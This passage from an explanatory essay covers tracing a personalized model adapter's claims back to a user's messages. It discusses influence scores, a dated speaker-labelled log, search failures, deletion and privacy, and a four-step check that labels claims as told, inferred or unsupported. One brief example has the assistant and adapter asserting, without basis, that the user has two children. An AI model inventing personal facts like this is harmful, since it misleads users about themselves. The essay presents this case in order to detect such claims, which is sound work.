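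An inferred fact is one that no message states. Any method that ranks messages by influence will still put some message first. For "Ingrid speaks French", that might be the message about her move to Lyon or a remark by Clara about speaking French there. The inference also depends on the base model's training data, from which the model learned which language people speak in Lyon, so a developer who searches only Ingrid's messages will miss part of the source.

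The sources' separate contributions also do not add up to their combined effect. Suppose the adapter gives "French" a probability of 0.85. Retraining without Ingrid's move lowers it to 0.60, retraining without Clara's remarks lowers it to 0.55, and retraining without both lowers it to 0.15. The separate drops are 0.25 and 0.30, but the combined drop is 0.70. Each source partly makes up for the other's absence, so there is no correct percentage to assign to either one.

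Sindlinger and colleagues found similar indirect influences on facts that the data did state. Between 4% and 9% of the most influential sentences expressed the right relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany when the question was about the capital of France. Another 2% to 13% contained the phrase for the relation but neither the subject nor the answer.

High influence scores alone don't prove that such text matters, but retraining without it can. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* did this for grammar. Removing influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern under test reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. A message can therefore be highly influential without stating the claim, so an influence score can't replace reading the message.

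### A dated log with speaker labels

The plain alternative is to keep the messages themselves in a searchable log, with a number, date and speaker for each:

| No. | Date | Speaker | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2041 | April 4 | Ingrid | "I moved to Lyon in March" |
| 2390 | June 12 | Tomas | "My French is finally good enough for the dentist" |
| 2755 | August 30 | Assistant | "There's a lake near Lyon your two children would love" |

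The date shows which of two conflicting statements is newer. The speaker label prevents Tomas's French from being attributed to Ingrid, and it marks the detail about two children as the assistant's guess even if a developer later trains on that chat. The labels have to cover quoted and forwarded text too, because Ingrid may paste someone else's words into her own message.

Searches can miss paraphrases. A keyword search for "lives in Lyon" will not find "Since spring I've had an address on the Rhône". Searching by meaning helps but is far from perfect. In *User as Engram*, systems that searched 100 stored facts were almost always right when the query repeated the stored wording, but only 60% to 75% of the time when the query paraphrased it.

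Larger logs are harder to search. Li also tested indirect questions and counted a search as successful if the top three results included every fact needed. Success fell from 62% with 34 facts to 9% with 1,000. The added facts belonged to other users, so filtering by speaker would have removed them. But three years of Ingrid's own messages would still contain many similar entries. Li used a small search model, and a stronger one would probably do better.

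Deleted messages cause a different error. If Ingrid deletes message 2041 after training, the adapter may still output "Lyon" while the log contains nothing about it. A developer can keep a list of the message numbers used to train each version of the adapter, so that a search at least shows that a training message is missing. Storing a digital fingerprint of the deleted text would be riskier, because anyone with access could use it to confirm a guess such as "I moved to Lyon in March". The log also omits what she said in person or in an app that the developer never connected.

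The log is itself a privacy risk because it makes years of private conversation easy to search, including messages from Tomas and Clara, who may never have agreed to this. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace can similarly make personal information in training data easier to find. Encrypting the log and storing it only on Ingrid's phone would limit the risk. Deleting the log would not remove the risk entirely, because the adapter may still reproduce some of the messages.

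### Checking one claim

Suppose the model outputs "Ingrid speaks French" and Ingrid wants to know where that came from. She can check it in four steps, each of which can fail:

1. **Search the log.** She searches for "French", "language" and "Lyon", and also by meaning, up to the date when the adapter's training data end. The results include messages 2041 and 2390. This step fails if she told the model in words that the search misses, or if the message is no longer there.

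2. **Check entailment.** She asks whether any result, read with its speaker and context, strictly implies the claim. Moving to Lyon does not, and message 2390 is about Tomas. If one did, the label would be "told". A language model can do this check for many claims, but it may accept a message that only makes the claim likely. Checking messages one at a time can also miss a told fact. If Ingrid had replied "same here" to Tomas, neither message alone would state that she speaks French, but together they would.

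3. **Compare with the base model.** A developer switches off the adapter and asks the base model how likely the claim is, first without any messages and then with Ingrid's own messages from the search. The invented figures below show what this might look like for French and for the two children.

| Model and prompt | "Speaks French" | "Has two children" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no messages | 0.04 | 0.30 |
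| Base model, with her messages | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Adapter, no messages | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Her messages make the claim about French much more likely but barely change the probability of the claim about children. The adapter's own probabilities are high for both, so they would not distinguish an inference from an invention. This step fails if the base model relies on a stereotype, or if the claim was already so likely that the messages could hardly raise its probability. It also shows only that the messages support the claim, not that the adapter used them.

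4. **Label the claim.** French gets the label "inferred", with message 2041 as its basis. The two children get "unsupported", which is safer than "invented" because the log may be incomplete. The labels do not settle whether either claim is true. The line between "inferred" and "unsupported" is also partly a matter of judgment, so Ingrid should be able to see the messages behind a label and change it.

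The procedure can still be useful with an imperfect search. Suppose 60 of the 100 claims from before are told, and the search finds the right message for 80% of those 60. The entailment check then accepts 95% of the told claims whose message was found and wrongly accepts 5% of the 40 claims that weren't told. About 48 claims get the label "told", and 96% of those labels are right. About 14 of the 52 unlabeled claims, or 27%, are also told. That share was 55% among the claims that the membership test on a news-trained adapter left unflagged.
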